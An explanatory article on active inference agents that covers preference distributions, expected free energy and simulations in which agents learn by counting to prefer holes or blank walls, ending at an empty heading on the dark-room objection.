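# Learned preferences and goal drift in active inference agents

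## How does an active inference agent represent what it wants?

Active inference is a theory of how agents perceive, learn and act. According to the theory, all three serve to reduce a single quantity, free energy, which roughly measures how badly an agent's model of the world fits its observations. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, developed the theory with many collaborators as an account of the brain. Researchers have since used it to model psychiatric disorders, design control systems and build artificial agents.

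An active inference agent represents its goals as a probability distribution over the things it might observe, and it acts so that its observations come to match that distribution. The observations with high probability are, in effect, its goals. In reinforcement learning, the standard method for training artificial agents by trial and error, the agent instead tries to collect as much as possible of a numerical reward that the environment provides. A researcher usually writes the active inference agent's distribution by hand, but the agent can also learn it from its own experience. Its goals may then change over time without anyone, including the agent, choosing the new goals on the basis of the old ones. This is goal drift, and how far it can go depends on how the agent stores and uses its preferences.

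### The parts of the model

Most simulations use a discrete version of the theory, with time in steps and finite lists of states, outcomes and actions. At each step the world is in a hidden state, which the agent cannot see directly. The state produces an outcome, which is anything the agent observes. A reward signal is an outcome like any other.

The agent's probabilistic model of all this is its generative model. Heins, Millidge and colleagues (2022), in *pymdp*, the paper that introduces an open-source software library of that name, build it from a handful of arrays, whose letters are common in the field:

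- A, the likelihood, gives the probability of each outcome in each hidden state.
- B, the transitions, gives the probability of moving from one state to another under each action.
- C, the preferences, records how strongly the agent favours each outcome.
- D, the initial states, holds the agent's belief about the state of the world before it has observed anything.
- E, the policy prior, is an optional baseline leaning towards some plans over others, which can serve as a store of habits.

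The agent uses A, B and D to predict what it will observe, while C specifies the observations it is to bring about, and these can differ widely. An animal caught in a snowstorm may predict that its body will cool, even though its C assigns nearly all the probability to a body temperature of 37 degrees. It looks for shelter because of this difference.

The usual name for C, "prior preferences", obscures this difference, because a prior is ordinarily a belief about how things are. In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues object that some of the literature uses the same symbol, P(o), for the preferences and the model's prediction of outcomes, although they are different distributions. They treat the preferences as a separate target distribution, outside the generative model. Heins and colleagues put them inside it, as a prior that biases the model towards the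 outcomes the agent is meant to reach. This choice matters little when the agent's preferences are fixed, but it matters much more when C can be revised in the light of evidence.

### Scoring a plan

Variational free energy, F, is an upper bound on surprise, the negative log probability of the agent's observations under its generative model. The agent adjusts its beliefs about the hidden states to make F as small as it can, which brings those beliefs close to what Bayes' rule would give.

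That takes care of perception, but F depends on observations the agent already has, and a plan concerns observations still to come. So the agent scores each plan with a second quantity, expected free energy, G. The theory's word for a plan is a policy, written π, and it means simply a sequence of actions. (In reinforcement learning a policy is a rule that maps states to actions.) In the form that Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues (2017), in *Active Inference*, give for one future time step,

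G(π) = KL[Q(o|π) || P(o|C)] + expected entropy of P(o|s)

and the agent adds up this score over the steps of the plan. Lower is better.

The first term is the risk. Q(o|π) is the distribution of outcomes the agent predicts if it follows the plan, which it computes by running its current beliefs about the state forward through B and then through A. P(o|C) is the preferred distribution. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under Q of ln(Q/P). It is zero when the two distributions are equal and large when the plan would probably lead to outcomes that C makes improbable.

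The second term, ambiguity, is the entropy of P(o|s) averaged over the states the agent expects to visit. This entropy measures how unpredictable the outcomes are even when the state is known. A noisy discotheque, an example from Friston and colleagues, scores badly on this term because someone who knows exactly where they are still cannot predict what they will hear next.

A little algebra splits the same quantity differently. The risk equals minus the entropy of the predicted outcomes, minus the average log preference. Adding the ambiguity gives

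G(π) = −(information gain about hidden states) − (expected log preference)

where the information gain is the entropy of the predicted outcomes less the ambiguity. A plan can therefore score well by leading to preferred outcomes or by teaching the agent something, and both count in the same units.

Champion and colleagues argue that nobody has given a rigorous mathematical justification for starting from the formula of risk over outcomes plus ambiguity, although one exists for a version with preferences over hidden states. Some modellers do set preferences over states, but the simulations below set them over outcomes. The objection doesn't affect the simulations' calculations, but it is relevant to whether an agent ought to minimise this quantity.

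From scores to choices is a short step. The agent gives each plan the probability

P(π) ∝ exp(−γG(π))

so a plan becomes exponentially less likely as its expected free energy rises. The number γ is the policy precision. At γ = 0 the agent ignores the scores and treats all plans alike, and as γ grows it settles more and more firmly on the best one. Suppose two plans differ by 8 units in G. With γ = 1 the better plan is almost 3,000 times as likely as the worse, with γ = 0.25 only about 7 times. Heins and colleagues set it to 16 by default, which leaves little to chance. In the model of Friston and colleagues γ is itself something the agent infers as it goes along: it rises when new observations make the agent's prospects look better than they did, and they connect this signal with dopamine. The full calculation also brings in ln E and the variational free energy of each plan, but the preferences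 act only through G.

### Preferences as log probabilities

G uses the logarithm of P(o|C), and researchers generally specify C on that scale. The probabilities are recovered by exponentiating each entry and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Adding the same constant to every entry multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which the division cancels. As Friston and colleagues note, preferences therefore depend only on the differences between entries. An agent with log preferences of 4, 0 and −4 for three outcomes is the same as one with 8, 4 and 0. The scale has no zero point that separates good outcomes from bad ones, and an outcome can gain probability only if others lose it.

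A reward function fits this format too, since one can read each reward as a log preference. But Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019) point out in *Active inference* that matching a distribution is a different aim from maximising reward, which means spending all one's time on the most rewarding outcome. Take an agent whose preferences put 70% on one outcome and 30% on another. A plan that yields the two in those proportions has a risk of zero. A plan that always yields the first has a risk of ln(1/0.7), about 0.36, so it is worse as far as risk goes. The difference between the two aims almost vanishes when nearly all the preferred probability is on one outcome.

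### The frozen lake

Sajid and colleagues tested these ideas on a small version of FrozenLake, a standard test environment from OpenAI's Gym collection. The lake is a grid of nine squares, numbered 1 to 9 along the rows. The agent starts in the corner at square 1 and can move left, right, up or down. Either square 6 or square 8 has a Frisbee, and the other has a hole in the ice. An episode ends when the agent reaches either of these squares, or after 15 moves. Reaching the Frisbee scores 100 and anything else scores nothing.

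The agent's model has 18 hidden states, one for each combination of nine locations and two contexts. The context determines which of the two squares holds the Frisbee. At every step the agent observes its position and a score signal, which is positive at the Frisbee, negative at the hole and neutral elsewhere. A links positions and contexts to these observations, and B encodes the permitted moves. Under D, the agent starts out certain that it is on square 1 and considers the two contexts equally likely. Its belief about the context at the end of one episode becomes its starting belief in the next.

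C holds the agent's log preferences over the signals it can observe. Sajid and colleagues set it to +4 for the positive signal and −4 for the negative one, measured in nats, the unit for natural-log probabilities. The difference is 8, so the agent expects to be at the goal e^8, or about 2,981, times as often as in the hole. If the neutral signal is set to 0, the preferred distribution is roughly 98.2% positive, 1.8% neutral and 0.03% negative. These values stay fixed for the whole experiment.

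Suppose we count only the score signal and a single step. In its first episode, the agent does not know where the Frisbee is, so a plan that heads for square 6 has an even chance of a log preference of +4 or −4. Its expected log preference is 0, the same as for staying on safe ice. But going to square 6 would also reveal which context the agent is in, and resolving that 50/50 uncertainty is worth ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, of information. This lowers G for the trip, so the agent goes. Whether it finds the Frisbee or falls in the hole, it then knows which square holds the Frisbee. From then on, a plan that ends at the Frisbee beats one that ends in the hole by the full 8 nats.

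In the stationary version of the test, the Frisbee stays on square 6. The agent's average score over 200 runs of 500 episodes each was 99.88, close to the 99.9 expected from a 50% chance of success in the first episode and no mistakes afterwards.

Sajid and colleagues also ran what they call a null model, the same agent with every log preference set to zero. It scored 50.03. A flat C makes all outcomes equally preferred, so the expected log preference is the same for every plan and G comes down to information gain alone. Finding the hole reveals where the Frisbee is just as well as finding the Frisbee reveals where the hole is. The agent therefore has no reason to favour one square over the other, ends up at each about equally often, and collects the 100 points about half the time. Once it knows the layout there is nothing further to learn, and its behaviour loses its purpose. Half marks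 here do not indicate an agent that is half competent. It understands the lake as well as the other agent does, and the gap of almost 50 points comes entirely from C. (In a separate set of runs with flat preferences the average was 44.00, with 8.67 moves per episode. Episodes that run out of moves score nothing, which could account for a figure somewhat below half.)

In a third variant, the agent disliked the hole but did not prefer the Frisbee to plain ice, and it scored 0. It circled the safe squares until its 15 moves ran out, because either of the other two squares might be the hole and it had no preference for the Frisbee to offset that risk. The penalty for the hole corresponded to a log preference of −ln 5, or −1.61. An even chance of that penalty lowers the expected log preference for a single step by 0.80 nats, which is more than the 0.69 nats of information the agent could gain.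 When the agent instead liked the Frisbee and was indifferent to the hole, it scored 99.50.

In another test, Sajid and colleagues swapped the Frisbee and the hole five times over 500 episodes. After each swap, the agent with fixed preferences went to the wrong square once, inferred from that failure that the context had changed, and headed for the other square in the next episode. Its average score was 98.90, which is what five lost episodes and one 50-50 guess would produce. C stayed the same throughout, although an observer who recorded only the agent's movements might well say that it wanted square 6 for a while and then wanted square 8. The agent's behaviour changed because its belief about the lake changed, so any claim that an agent's goals have drifted must first rule out a change in belief.

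The designer sets the agent's preference distribution, C, by hand. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) note in *Prior preferences in active inference agents* that the literature has paid hardly any attention to how to specify this distribution, or to how that choice affects an agent's inference and learning. This is less of a problem for the other main parts of the model, because the agent can correct them. In Friston and colleagues' scheme, the agent keeps running counts for A, B and D and uses them to revise all three from experience, while C stays as the designer set it. But C is formally the same sort of object as D, a list of probabilities, so the same arithmetic would work on it. This raises the question of whether experience should also update an agent's preferences.

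## How can an agent learn its preferences by counting outcomes?

An agent can learn its preferences by counting how often it observes each outcome and preferring each in proportion to its count. This is the textbook Bayesian method for estimating unknown probabilities, such as those of a loaded die from a record of its rolls. When an agent applies it to C, any outcome it frequently observes becomes a goal. Sajid and colleagues tried this on the frozen lake in a further set of runs for which they wrote no preferences.

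### A distribution over preferences

An agent with fixed preferences needs only one list of preferred probabilities. An agent that learns them also needs some way to represent how unsure it is about the list, so it holds a probability distribution over all the lists it might have. The usual choice is a Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive number, or count, for each outcome. If C_i is the preferred probability of outcome i and c_i is its count, the density of any particular list is proportional to

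C_1^(c_1 − 1) × C_2^(c_2 − 1) × … × C_k^(c_k − 1)

When every count is 1, all the exponents are zero and every list is equally plausible. As the counts grow, the distribution concentrates around lists that match the counts' proportions.

The Dirichlet is popular because it makes learning so easy. Bayes' rule tells the agent to multiply the density of each list by the probability that the list gives to the outcome it has just observed. For outcome i that probability is C_i, so the multiplication raises one exponent by one and leaves another Dirichlet, with c_i larger by 1. Preference learning then comes down to addition:

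c_i ← c_i + α × o_i

Here o_i is 1 for the observed outcome and 0 for all others. The learning rate α sets how many counts each observation adds, and α = 1 gives the exact Bayesian update.

To score a plan, the agent needs a single log preference for each outcome, and there are two common ways to get one from the counts. The first is to take the logarithm of the Dirichlet mean, c_i/c_0, which is the outcome's count divided by the sum of all the counts.

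The second is the expected logarithm, ψ(c_i) − ψ(c_0), where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. It is the average of ln C_i over all the lists the agent considers possible, weighted by their plausibility. For large x, ψ(x) is close to ln x − 1/(2x), so the two methods give nearly the same value for an outcome the agent has observed many times. For a rare outcome the expected logarithm is lower, because some of the possible lists give it almost no probability, and the very negative logarithms of those probabilities reduce the average.

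### An example: ten steps in the hole

Suppose the agent starts with a count of 1 for each of the three score signals on the frozen lake. It crosses three squares of plain ice, then falls into the hole and stays there for ten steps. It never sees the Frisbee. With α = 1, the counts change as follows.

| Signal | Count before | Count after | Mean | Log of the mean | Expected log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
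| Hole | 1 | 11 | 0.69 | −0.37 | −0.39 |
| Neutral | 1 | 4 | 0.25 | −1.39 | −1.48 |
| Goal | 1 | 1 | 0.06 | −2.77 | −3.32 |

The agent now prefers the hole to the goal by ln 11 (2.4 nats) if it uses the means, or by 2.9 nats if it uses expected logarithms. The goal became less preferred only because the other counts grew. Its own count has not changed, and the agent has had no bad experience of it.

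In the runs with hand-written preferences, the gap between the Frisbee and the hole was 8 nats. To learn an equally strong preference for the hole, the agent needs a hole count e^8 times the Frisbee count, which takes about 2,980 observations of the hole (or 1,674 with expected logarithms). Early observations change the preference most, with the first hole adding ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and the tenth less than 0.1.

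The starting counts also determine how much a single observation can shift the distribution. In the frozen-lake study, Sajid and colleagues started the preference counts at 1 and the counts for the likelihood, A, at 5, so the agent's preferences initially changed more readily than its beliefs about the likelihood. With three possible signals, one observation moves a preference from 1/3 to 1/2, but moves the corresponding entry in the likelihood only from 1/3 to 3/8.

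### Curiosity about preferences

When an agent is unsure of its preferences (C), its plans also take into account what it could learn about them. In the general form given by Heins and colleagues, when an agent holds a distribution over a model parameter, expected free energy (G) gains a term for the information a plan would provide about that parameter. This information lowers G, just as information about hidden states does.

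For preference counts, the information gained from one observation of outcome i is the divergence between the Dirichlet after the update and the Dirichlet before it. With α = 1 this is

ln c_0 − ln c_i + ψ(c_i + 1) − ψ(c_0 + 1) ≈ ½(1/c_i − 1/c_0)

Because c_i is in the denominator, the gain is largest for outcomes the agent has rarely seen. At the start of the example each signal is worth 0.27 nats. After the ten steps in the hole, an eleventh is worth only 0.01, while a first sight of the goal is worth 0.39. (The approximation runs high when counts are near 1, and gives 0.47 for the goal.)

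This bonus makes an unfamiliar outcome more attractive, but between two plans that each lead to one certain outcome, the agent still favours the one whose outcome it has seen more often. If we add the exact gain to the log of the mean, the terms ln c_i and ln c_0 cancel, leaving ψ(c_i + 1) − ψ(c_0 + 1), which always rises with c_i. In the example, the bonus shrinks the hole's lead over the goal from 2.4 nats to 2.0.

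Any substantial incentive to explore must therefore come from other parts of G, mainly from uncertainty about the world. In some of the frozen-lake runs, the agent learned the likelihood and its preferences at the same time. Sajid and colleagues report that the combined uncertainty made every square worth visiting at first. Most of that attraction probably came from uncertainty about the likelihood, since the agent could still learn what happens on a square it hadn't visited.

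### Pepper and its two loops

A table of counts is enough for an environment with nine squares. *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning* (Sajid, Tigas and colleagues, 2021) applies the same rule to agents that see images, in a method called Pepper.

They first trained a neural network to act as the agent's generative model. It compresses the images seen so far into a latent state, which serves as the hidden state, and predicts what the agent will see if it takes a given series of actions. They built it on Dreamer V2, an existing reinforcement learning system, but left out the component that learns which actions to take. Then they froze the network's weights, so that from then on the agent could learn only its preferences.

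The inner loop runs over the time steps of one episode:

1. The network infers the current latent state from the latest image and the history.
2. A planner generates random sequences of actions, 15 steps long, and computes G for each under the current preferences.
3. The agent acts on the sequence with the lowest G.
4. It receives a new observation, stores it, and plans again.

The outer loop runs for 50 episodes. When an episode ends, the agent adds α times the stored observations to its Dirichlet counts, which all start at 1. The environment then resets, and the agent begins the next episode with the revised preferences. An episode lasts 50 steps on a larger, 16-by-16 frozen lake and 200 steps in TileWorld, a small three-dimensional room with coloured floor tiles.

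The agent can tell a goal tile from a hole or from plain ice, but neither loop marks any of them as better. Its preferences influence where it goes, which determines what it sees, and what it sees becomes its preferences for the next episode.

These preferences can become about as strong as hand-written ones within a single experiment. With α = 1, an agent that observed the same kind of tile at every step on the lake would end with a count of 2,501 for that kind and a count of 1 for any kind it never saw. That is a gap of 7.8 nats, close to the 8 in the earlier study. In TileWorld, with 10,000 steps, the gap would be 9.2 nats.

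### What to count, and when

The rule leaves the designer several choices, starting with what to count. The agents in the small frozen-lake study counted the score signals they observed. One version of Pepper counts reward signals, which are much the same thing, and another counts latent states. The reward version has only four categories on the lake, so it can learn to prefer plain ice but not one patch of ice over another. The state version has 64 categories in each of 50 dimensions, so its preferences can be far more specific.

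The state version also changes the formula for G, which now compares predicted states with preferred states and adds an ambiguity term. According to Champion and colleagues, this is the version that has a rigorous justification. Sajid and colleagues write the preferred distribution over states as D, which elsewhere stands for the agent's initial belief about its state.

The agent can only count the states its model infers. In Pepper's pseudocode, the agent counts a state that the network predicts from the history, before it takes in the current image. If the model is poor, the agent may come to prefer something that never happened. The Pepper paper warns that with an unsuitable model the learned preferences may not match the observations.

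The designer must also choose between one set of counts for the whole episode and a separate set for each time step. The frozen-lake agent kept separate sets, so it could learn to prefer plain ice at the first three steps and something else at the fourth. Pepper pools its counts across time steps. Pooled counts don't record the order of outcomes, but they build up much faster. In the example above, one episode with ten steps in the hole gives a pooled preference of 2.4 nats over the goal. With separate sets, the same episode adds one observation to each of ten tables and gives 0.69 nats at each step. To reach 8 nats, the agent would need about 300 such episodes with pooled counts and about 3,000 with separate ones.

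Both studies describe updating the counts at the end of each episode, but Pepper's pseudocode puts the update inside the loop over time steps. A given series of observations produces the same final counts either way, but the agent's behaviour during the episode can differ. After three steps on plain ice, an agent that updates at every step has counts of 4 for neutral and 1 for everything else. It already prefers ice to both the hole and the goal by ln 4 (1.4 nats), before it has seen either of them. An agent that waits until the end of the episode is still indifferent at that point, and is more likely to go on to find one of them.

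Finally, the agent can sample from the Dirichlet instead of averaging over it. The main text of the Pepper paper describes this method, Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one list of preferences at random from the distribution and plans as if that list were correct. The paper's appendix describes the simpler method of dividing each count by the total. With all counts at 1, a draw is as likely to favour the goal over the hole as the reverse, so a new agent could switch between the two from one draw to the next. After the ten steps in the hole, a draw has only a 1 in 2,048 chance of ranking the goal higher. An agent that uses the means starts out indifferent and leans towards the hole from the first observation onwards.

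In another variant, Sajid and colleagues had the agent discard old counts after five episodes, which limits how strong any preference can become.

### How standard is the rule?

Active inference agents routinely learn every other part of their model by counting, but not their preferences. Heins and colleagues derive count updates for A, B and D, and their library has a function for each. The user supplies the preferences as an array, C. This array can vary between time steps, so a designer can schedule a change of goals in advance, but the paper gives no rule for learning it.

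The updates for A, B and D all come from minimising variational free energy, F. Preferences act only through G and don't appear in F, so minimising F gives no rule for updating C. Deriving the counting rule for C requires the further assumption that the agent's observations are samples from the distribution it prefers. The arithmetic works the same way whether or not the agent has grounds for that assumption.

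A researcher can implement the preference rule with little extra code by reusing the function that updates D. That function adds the agent's belief about its initial state to a list of counts. To learn preferences, the researcher gives it the observed outcome instead and uses the result as C.

Since 2022, the developers have rebuilt the library around JAX, a system for fast numerical computing, according to pymdp's *Announcement* of version 1.0.0. The treatment of preferences looks much the same. In the documentation's example, the user still passes in C when creating the agent. According to pymdp's *NumPy/legacy to JAX Migration* guide, the software writes back new versions of A, B and an optional array called I after a learning update.

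The other widely used program is SPM, a MATLAB package from neuroimaging in which one function, spm_MDP_VB_X.m, runs a whole active inference simulation. Heins and colleagues describe this function only in outline, so their paper doesn't show whether it keeps preference counts. They note that researchers often edit it by hand for their own experiments.

Nor is counting the only way to learn C. Paul, Sajid and colleagues (2023), in *On Efficient Computation in Active Inference*, use counts for A and B but learn preferences from reward. Their agent keeps a desirability score c(o) for each observation, and after each step it updates the score of the observation it has just left:

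c(o_t) ← (1 − η) c(o_t) + η exp(r_t) c(o_{t+1})

Here r_t is the reward and η is a learning rate that falls over time. Exponentiating the scores and normalising them gives C. An observation becomes more desirable if it brings a reward or leads to an observation that is already desirable. The value of a goal therefore spreads back along the path towards it, so the agent can reach the goal without planning the whole route.

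Under this rule, repeated visits to a square don't by themselves make the agent prefer it. If the reward is zero and all the scores are equal, the update leaves the scores unchanged, even after a thousand visits to the same square. Under the counting rule, a thousand visits would put that square's score ln 1,001, or about 6.9 nats, above the score of a square the agent had never seen.

The drawback of the reward-based rule is that someone has to specify the reward, which Pepper is meant to make unnecessary. Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that without a reward function, a designer has no clear way to tell the agent what to do. They advise against using Pepper where people need to control the agent's behaviour, as with autonomous vehicles, unless the agent learns precise preferences under supervision.

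## What did simulated agents learn to prefer?

The agents learned to prefer whatever they kept observing, including things no designer would have chosen for them, such as a hole in the ice or a blank grey wall. The experiments are small, and most come from one research group. They are relevant to an old objection to the theory, that an agent that tries to avoid surprise should shut itself in a dark room and stay there.

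### The small lake without preferences

Sajid and colleagues reused their nine-square lake, kept the Frisbee and the hole in fixed places, and removed all of the agent's preferences. They then let the agent learn only the likelihood, then only its preferences, and finally both.

Sajid and colleagues ran 15 trials of the agent that learned only the likelihood. It had no preferences, so it explored. In one trial it moved from square 1 to 2, 3 and then down to 6, without stepping on any square twice, and over the next four episodes it took new routes that did not overlap. They regard this as true exploration rather than random movement, and argue that reinforcement learning could not motivate it because there is no reward to seek.

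Their own results make that claim look too strong. An earlier test set every reward to zero and included an agent using Q-learning, a basic method that learns the value of each action in each state. That agent circled for all 15 moves and scored 0. But a Bayesian reinforcement learning agent, which keeps a probability distribution over the ways the world might be, kept exploring and scored 39.94, not far from the active inference agent's 44.00. Tracking uncertainty seems to matter more here than whether the agent uses active inference or reinforcement learning.

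### How the hole became attractive

Sajid and colleagues next stopped the agent from learning the likelihood and let it learn only its preferences, in 10 runs for each of two kinds of outcome. In one kind, the agent came across the hole first, kept falling into it, and learned to prefer it. In the other, it kept getting the Frisbee and learned to prefer that. Sajid and colleagues do not explain in the main text whether they arranged the first encounter or left it to chance.

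Once the agent reaches either square, it cannot leave. In these runs the episode continued until the 15 moves ran out, whereas in the scored runs it ended on arrival. The shortest route to either square takes three moves, so an agent that heads straight for the hole sees the neutral signal at the first three time steps and the hole signal at the remaining 12, if we count 15 time steps in all.

This agent keeps separate preference counts for each time step, so one fall makes it prefer the hole to the Frisbee by only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, at each step from the fourth onwards. But a plan's score is the sum over all its steps. If the agent plans to the end of the episode, the route to the hole scores 12 × 0.69, or 8.3 nats, higher than the route to the Frisbee. At a policy precision of 1, the agent would then be 2^12, or 4,096, times as likely to choose the route to the hole as the route to the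 Frisbee.

The hole becomes a goal in the actual runs largely because the agent cannot get out of it, and so keeps observing it. Suppose instead that each episode had ended as soon as the agent reached the hole, and that the agent had pooled its counts across time steps. Each episode would then have added three counts for plain ice and one for the hole. After five episodes the counts would be 16 and 6, and the agent would prefer plain ice to the hole by about 1 nat, despite having had the same accidents in the same places.

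According to the paper, as the outcome grows familiar, the agent concludes, "I am the sort of creature that enjoys spending time in holes". In the model, this conclusion is a set of counts. The agent has no record of having enjoyed anything, and no signal in the simulation gets better or worse with the time it spends in the hole.

Averaging scores across agents can also hide learned goals, so each agent has to be followed separately. The agent with flat, fixed preferences reached the Frisbee about half the time. A large group of preference learners could have the same average if half of them came across the Frisbee first, even though some would go to it in nearly every episode and others almost never would.

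### Curiosity against familiarity

In the last set of 10 runs, the agent learned both the likelihood and its preferences. At first it found every location worth visiting. Sajid and colleagues report that after enough episodes it had learned to prefer hiding in the hole, and that after five trials it went straight there.

This agent needs longer than the one with a known likelihood because it doesn't initially know what it will observe on each square. It can't use a preference for the hole signal to plan until it can predict where it will get that signal. It does know where it is, because it knows its starting square and how its moves work.

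A rough calculation shows that the two kinds of learning strengthen each other. It assumes that the hole is on square 6, the agent spends 12 steps there in every episode, and each observation adds one count. As in the paper, the counts start at 5 for each entry of the likelihood and 1 for each preference. The calculation ignores the two contexts. The last column gives the advantage, per time step, of standing on square 6 rather than on a square the agent has never visited.

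| Episodes so far | Predicted chance of the hole signal on square 6 | Preference for the hole signal over the others (nats) | Advantage of square 6 per step (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 1.10 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 1.79 | 0.96 |

Curiosity about the unvisited square works against the pull of the hole. A first look at the square would give the agent about 0.15 nats of information about the likelihood, counting both the score and position signals. After one episode, curiosity and preference are about equal. By the fifth, the pull of the hole is about six times as strong, and curiosity has also weakened wherever the agent has already looked. The real runs were messier, since an agent that explores before it falls in collects fewer hole observations per episode, but the calculation gives the right order of magnitude,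 which is a handful of episodes.

Sajid and colleagues describe these runs inconsistently in the preprint. They first write that the agent learned to hide in holes, but later write of the same figure that the agent prefers safe patches at the first three time steps and goal patches after that. An agent cannot have a high preference for holes and for safe or goal patches at the same step. The discrepancy does not affect the mechanism, which treats the hole and Frisbee signals identically. It does mean that the runs cannot support any claim about whether such agents tend to end up preferring holes or Frisbees, and the paper gives no tally over the 10 runs.

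Sajid and colleagues count a hole-seeking agent as a success because they define success as learning a consistent set of behaviours and keeping to it. They also suggest that the outcomes an agent can achieve are ones that support its viability in that environment. The lake simulations don't test this second claim, because an agent that spends 12 steps in the hole starts the next episode as well off as one that found the Frisbee, so viability plays no part in what it learns. Sajid and colleagues describe the simulations as an illustration of the concepts, not a demonstration of their implications, and runs on nine squares can't provide much more than an illustration.

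### What a changing map does

The hole never moved in these runs, but in a changing world an agent's accumulated counts might slow its adaptation. There is a hint of this in the scored runs. When Sajid and colleagues swapped the hole and the Frisbee, their Bayesian reinforcement learning agent took longer to recover with each swap, because it had accumulated more counts about where the reward was. Its average score fell from 99.76 on the fixed lake to 64.39 when the two were swapped. Preference counts accumulate in the same way. But a hole-seeking agent prefers the hole signal rather than square 6 itself, so if it inferred a swap, it would presumably follow the hole to its new square.

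Sajid, Tigas and colleagues tested changing maps directly with Pepper, the method that adds preference learning to a trained and then frozen neural network. They put 10 agents on the 16-by-16 lake for 50 episodes of 50 steps, at five volatility levels, from a constant map to 100% volatility.

They measured exploration by the Hausdorff distance between the paths an agent took in different episodes. To compute it for two paths, take each point on one path and find its distance to the nearest point on the other. Do the same in the opposite direction, and keep the largest of all these distances. In symbols, for paths X and Y,

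H(X, Y) = max{ max over x of min over y of d(x, y), max over y of min over x of d(x, y) }

If an agent repeats its route exactly, the distance is 0. If it repeats the route but adds a detour whose farthest point is six squares from the old route, the distance is 6. A low value suggests that the agent is satisfying settled preferences, and a high value suggests that it is still exploring.

The measure is crude. It depends only on the most distant point, so an agent that makes the detour once gets the same score as one that spends most of the episode there. It also doesn't reflect the reason for the difference. An agent with two favourite places at opposite ends of the lake, alternating between them from one episode to the next, would appear to explore a lot.

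On a constant map, the agents developed confident preferences and acted on them, as the small-lake results would suggest. Exploration increased with volatility until it peaked at 50% volatility, then declined. At 100% volatility, the agents had settled on two preferred places.

According to the abstract of the Pepper paper, volatility keeps preferences uncertain and so keeps the agent exploring. This simpler account fits the rising half of the curve but not the falling half. Perhaps under constant change the agent can rely on only the few things that all the maps share, and these collect most of the counts. The reported results do not settle whether this explains the fall. The position of the peak is also approximate, given only 10 agents and five levels of volatility.

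An agent with two preferred places can still prefer each of them strongly. If it split its 2,500 steps evenly between two kinds of state, it would prefer each to an unvisited one by 7.1 nats, compared with 7.8 if it had spent every step in one. Splitting the steps lowers the preference by only ln 2, because the preference grows with the logarithm of the count.

The phrase "preference uncertainty" is also ambiguous, as it can describe two different agents. A new agent with a count of 1 in each of 64 categories is uncertain because a single observation doubles its count for one of them. An agent that has spread 2,500 observations evenly over the 64 categories has about 40 in each. Its preferences are just as flat, but another observation hardly changes them, so it could be described as confident that it has no favourite.

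Such an agent can still have a reason to roam. In the version of Pepper that counts states, the risk of a plan under preferences that are flat over k states is

ln k − (entropy of the predicted states)

and it is smallest when the plan could lead almost anywhere. A flat preference therefore works as a preference for plans with an open outcome, at least until the ambiguity term outweighs it. This incentive would remain even after the agent had nothing left to learn about its own preferences.

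### Common tiles and forgotten preferences

When Pepper counted reward signals instead of states, the agents' preferences drifted toward the most common kind of tile, which on a frozen lake is normally plain ice. Suppose an agent sees plain ice on 45 of its 50 steps and a hole on the other 5. After one episode its counts are 46 and 6, and it prefers ice to holes by 2.0 nats. This difference depends on the lake's mix of tiles and the agent's route. If the lake had more holes and the agent moved as before, its learned preference for holes would be higher.

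A preference for plain ice also leaves the agent a lot of freedom, because almost any route satisfies it. This agent might cover the whole lake while acting on a strong preference, whereas an agent that prefers one particular latent state has to go wherever the network infers that state. How much an agent appears to explore therefore depends partly on what it counts. Sajid's *Information-based exploration under active inference*, the abstract of a talk at a NeurIPS machine learning workshop, likewise connects the balance between exploring and exploiting with how the agent encodes its preferences.

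The Pepper agent that discarded its counts every five episodes could collect at most 250 observations on the large lake before it started again. Its preference for the most familiar outcome over one it had never seen could therefore reach ln 251, or 5.5 nats, compared with 7.8 after 50 episodes without forgetting. Discarding up to nine-tenths of the evidence lowered the maximum by only 2.3 nats. Five episodes were enough to make the agent about 250 times as likely to choose the familiar outcome as the unfamiliar one, at a policy precision of 1 and over a single step.

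Forgetting should have more effect on how long a preference lasts. If all the counts return to 1, the agent is indifferent again, and its next few episodes determine what it will prefer for a while. It may well settle on the same thing, since the map and the network haven't changed, or it may encounter something else first and come to prefer that. Over 50 episodes, such an agent could have up to 10 successive goals, each unrelated to the last. Forgetting keeps the agent from getting stuck, but it doesn't help the agent retain a goal that someone might have wanted it to keep.

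### Later studies

Sajid, Tigas and Friston followed up the lake experiments in 2022 with *Active inference preference learning and adaptive behaviour*. They again used a modified FrozenLake without an external reward signal, and gave the agents a fixed model of their environment. Without volatility, the agents developed confident beliefs about their own behaviour and acted to satisfy them. With volatility, their preferences remained uncertain and they explored. This agrees with the Pepper results but does not independently confirm them, because all three researchers had also worked on Pepper and the environment is nearly the same.

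The paper concludes that its agents can learn preferences that depend on context, and introduces the idea with the example of a person who wears a raincoat in the rain and takes it off indoors. Fixed preferences explain this example equally well, because someone who always prefers to be dry and comfortable would do the same. Only their belief changes, as it did for the lake agent when the Frisbee moved. To show that the preference itself depends on context, an experimenter would have to find that the agent chooses differently in different contexts even when its beliefs about the consequences of its actions stay the same.

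More recently, Torresan and colleagues (2025) compared four agents, but they gave each one a fixed type of preference distribution. Their comparison is about how designers can specify preferences, and does not test what an agent would learn to prefer on its own.

### Staring at the wall

In TileWorld, the small three-dimensional room, the Pepper researchers ran three agents. Some of these agents ended up staring at the grey walls.

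The counting rule explains this. An agent that stays put facing a wall receives the same image at every step, so it probably infers the same latent state each time, and that state collects all the counts. After one episode of 200 steps, the state would have a count of 201, against 1 for a state the agent never entered, a gap of 5.3 nats. A view across the coloured floor changes as the agent moves, so its counts are spread over many states. A blank wall is also easy to predict, so the ambiguity term penalises it little.

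These agents are a better test than the hole-seekers in one respect, because an agent facing a wall can turn round at any step. The hole held its agent until the end of the episode, whatever the agent preferred. An agent that keeps looking at the wall does so because its plans favour the wall. But three agents are far too few to estimate how often this would happen, or to tell whether it depends on a peculiarity of the trained network. The room also contained no task, so the agents gave up nothing by looking at a wall.

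### The dark-room objection

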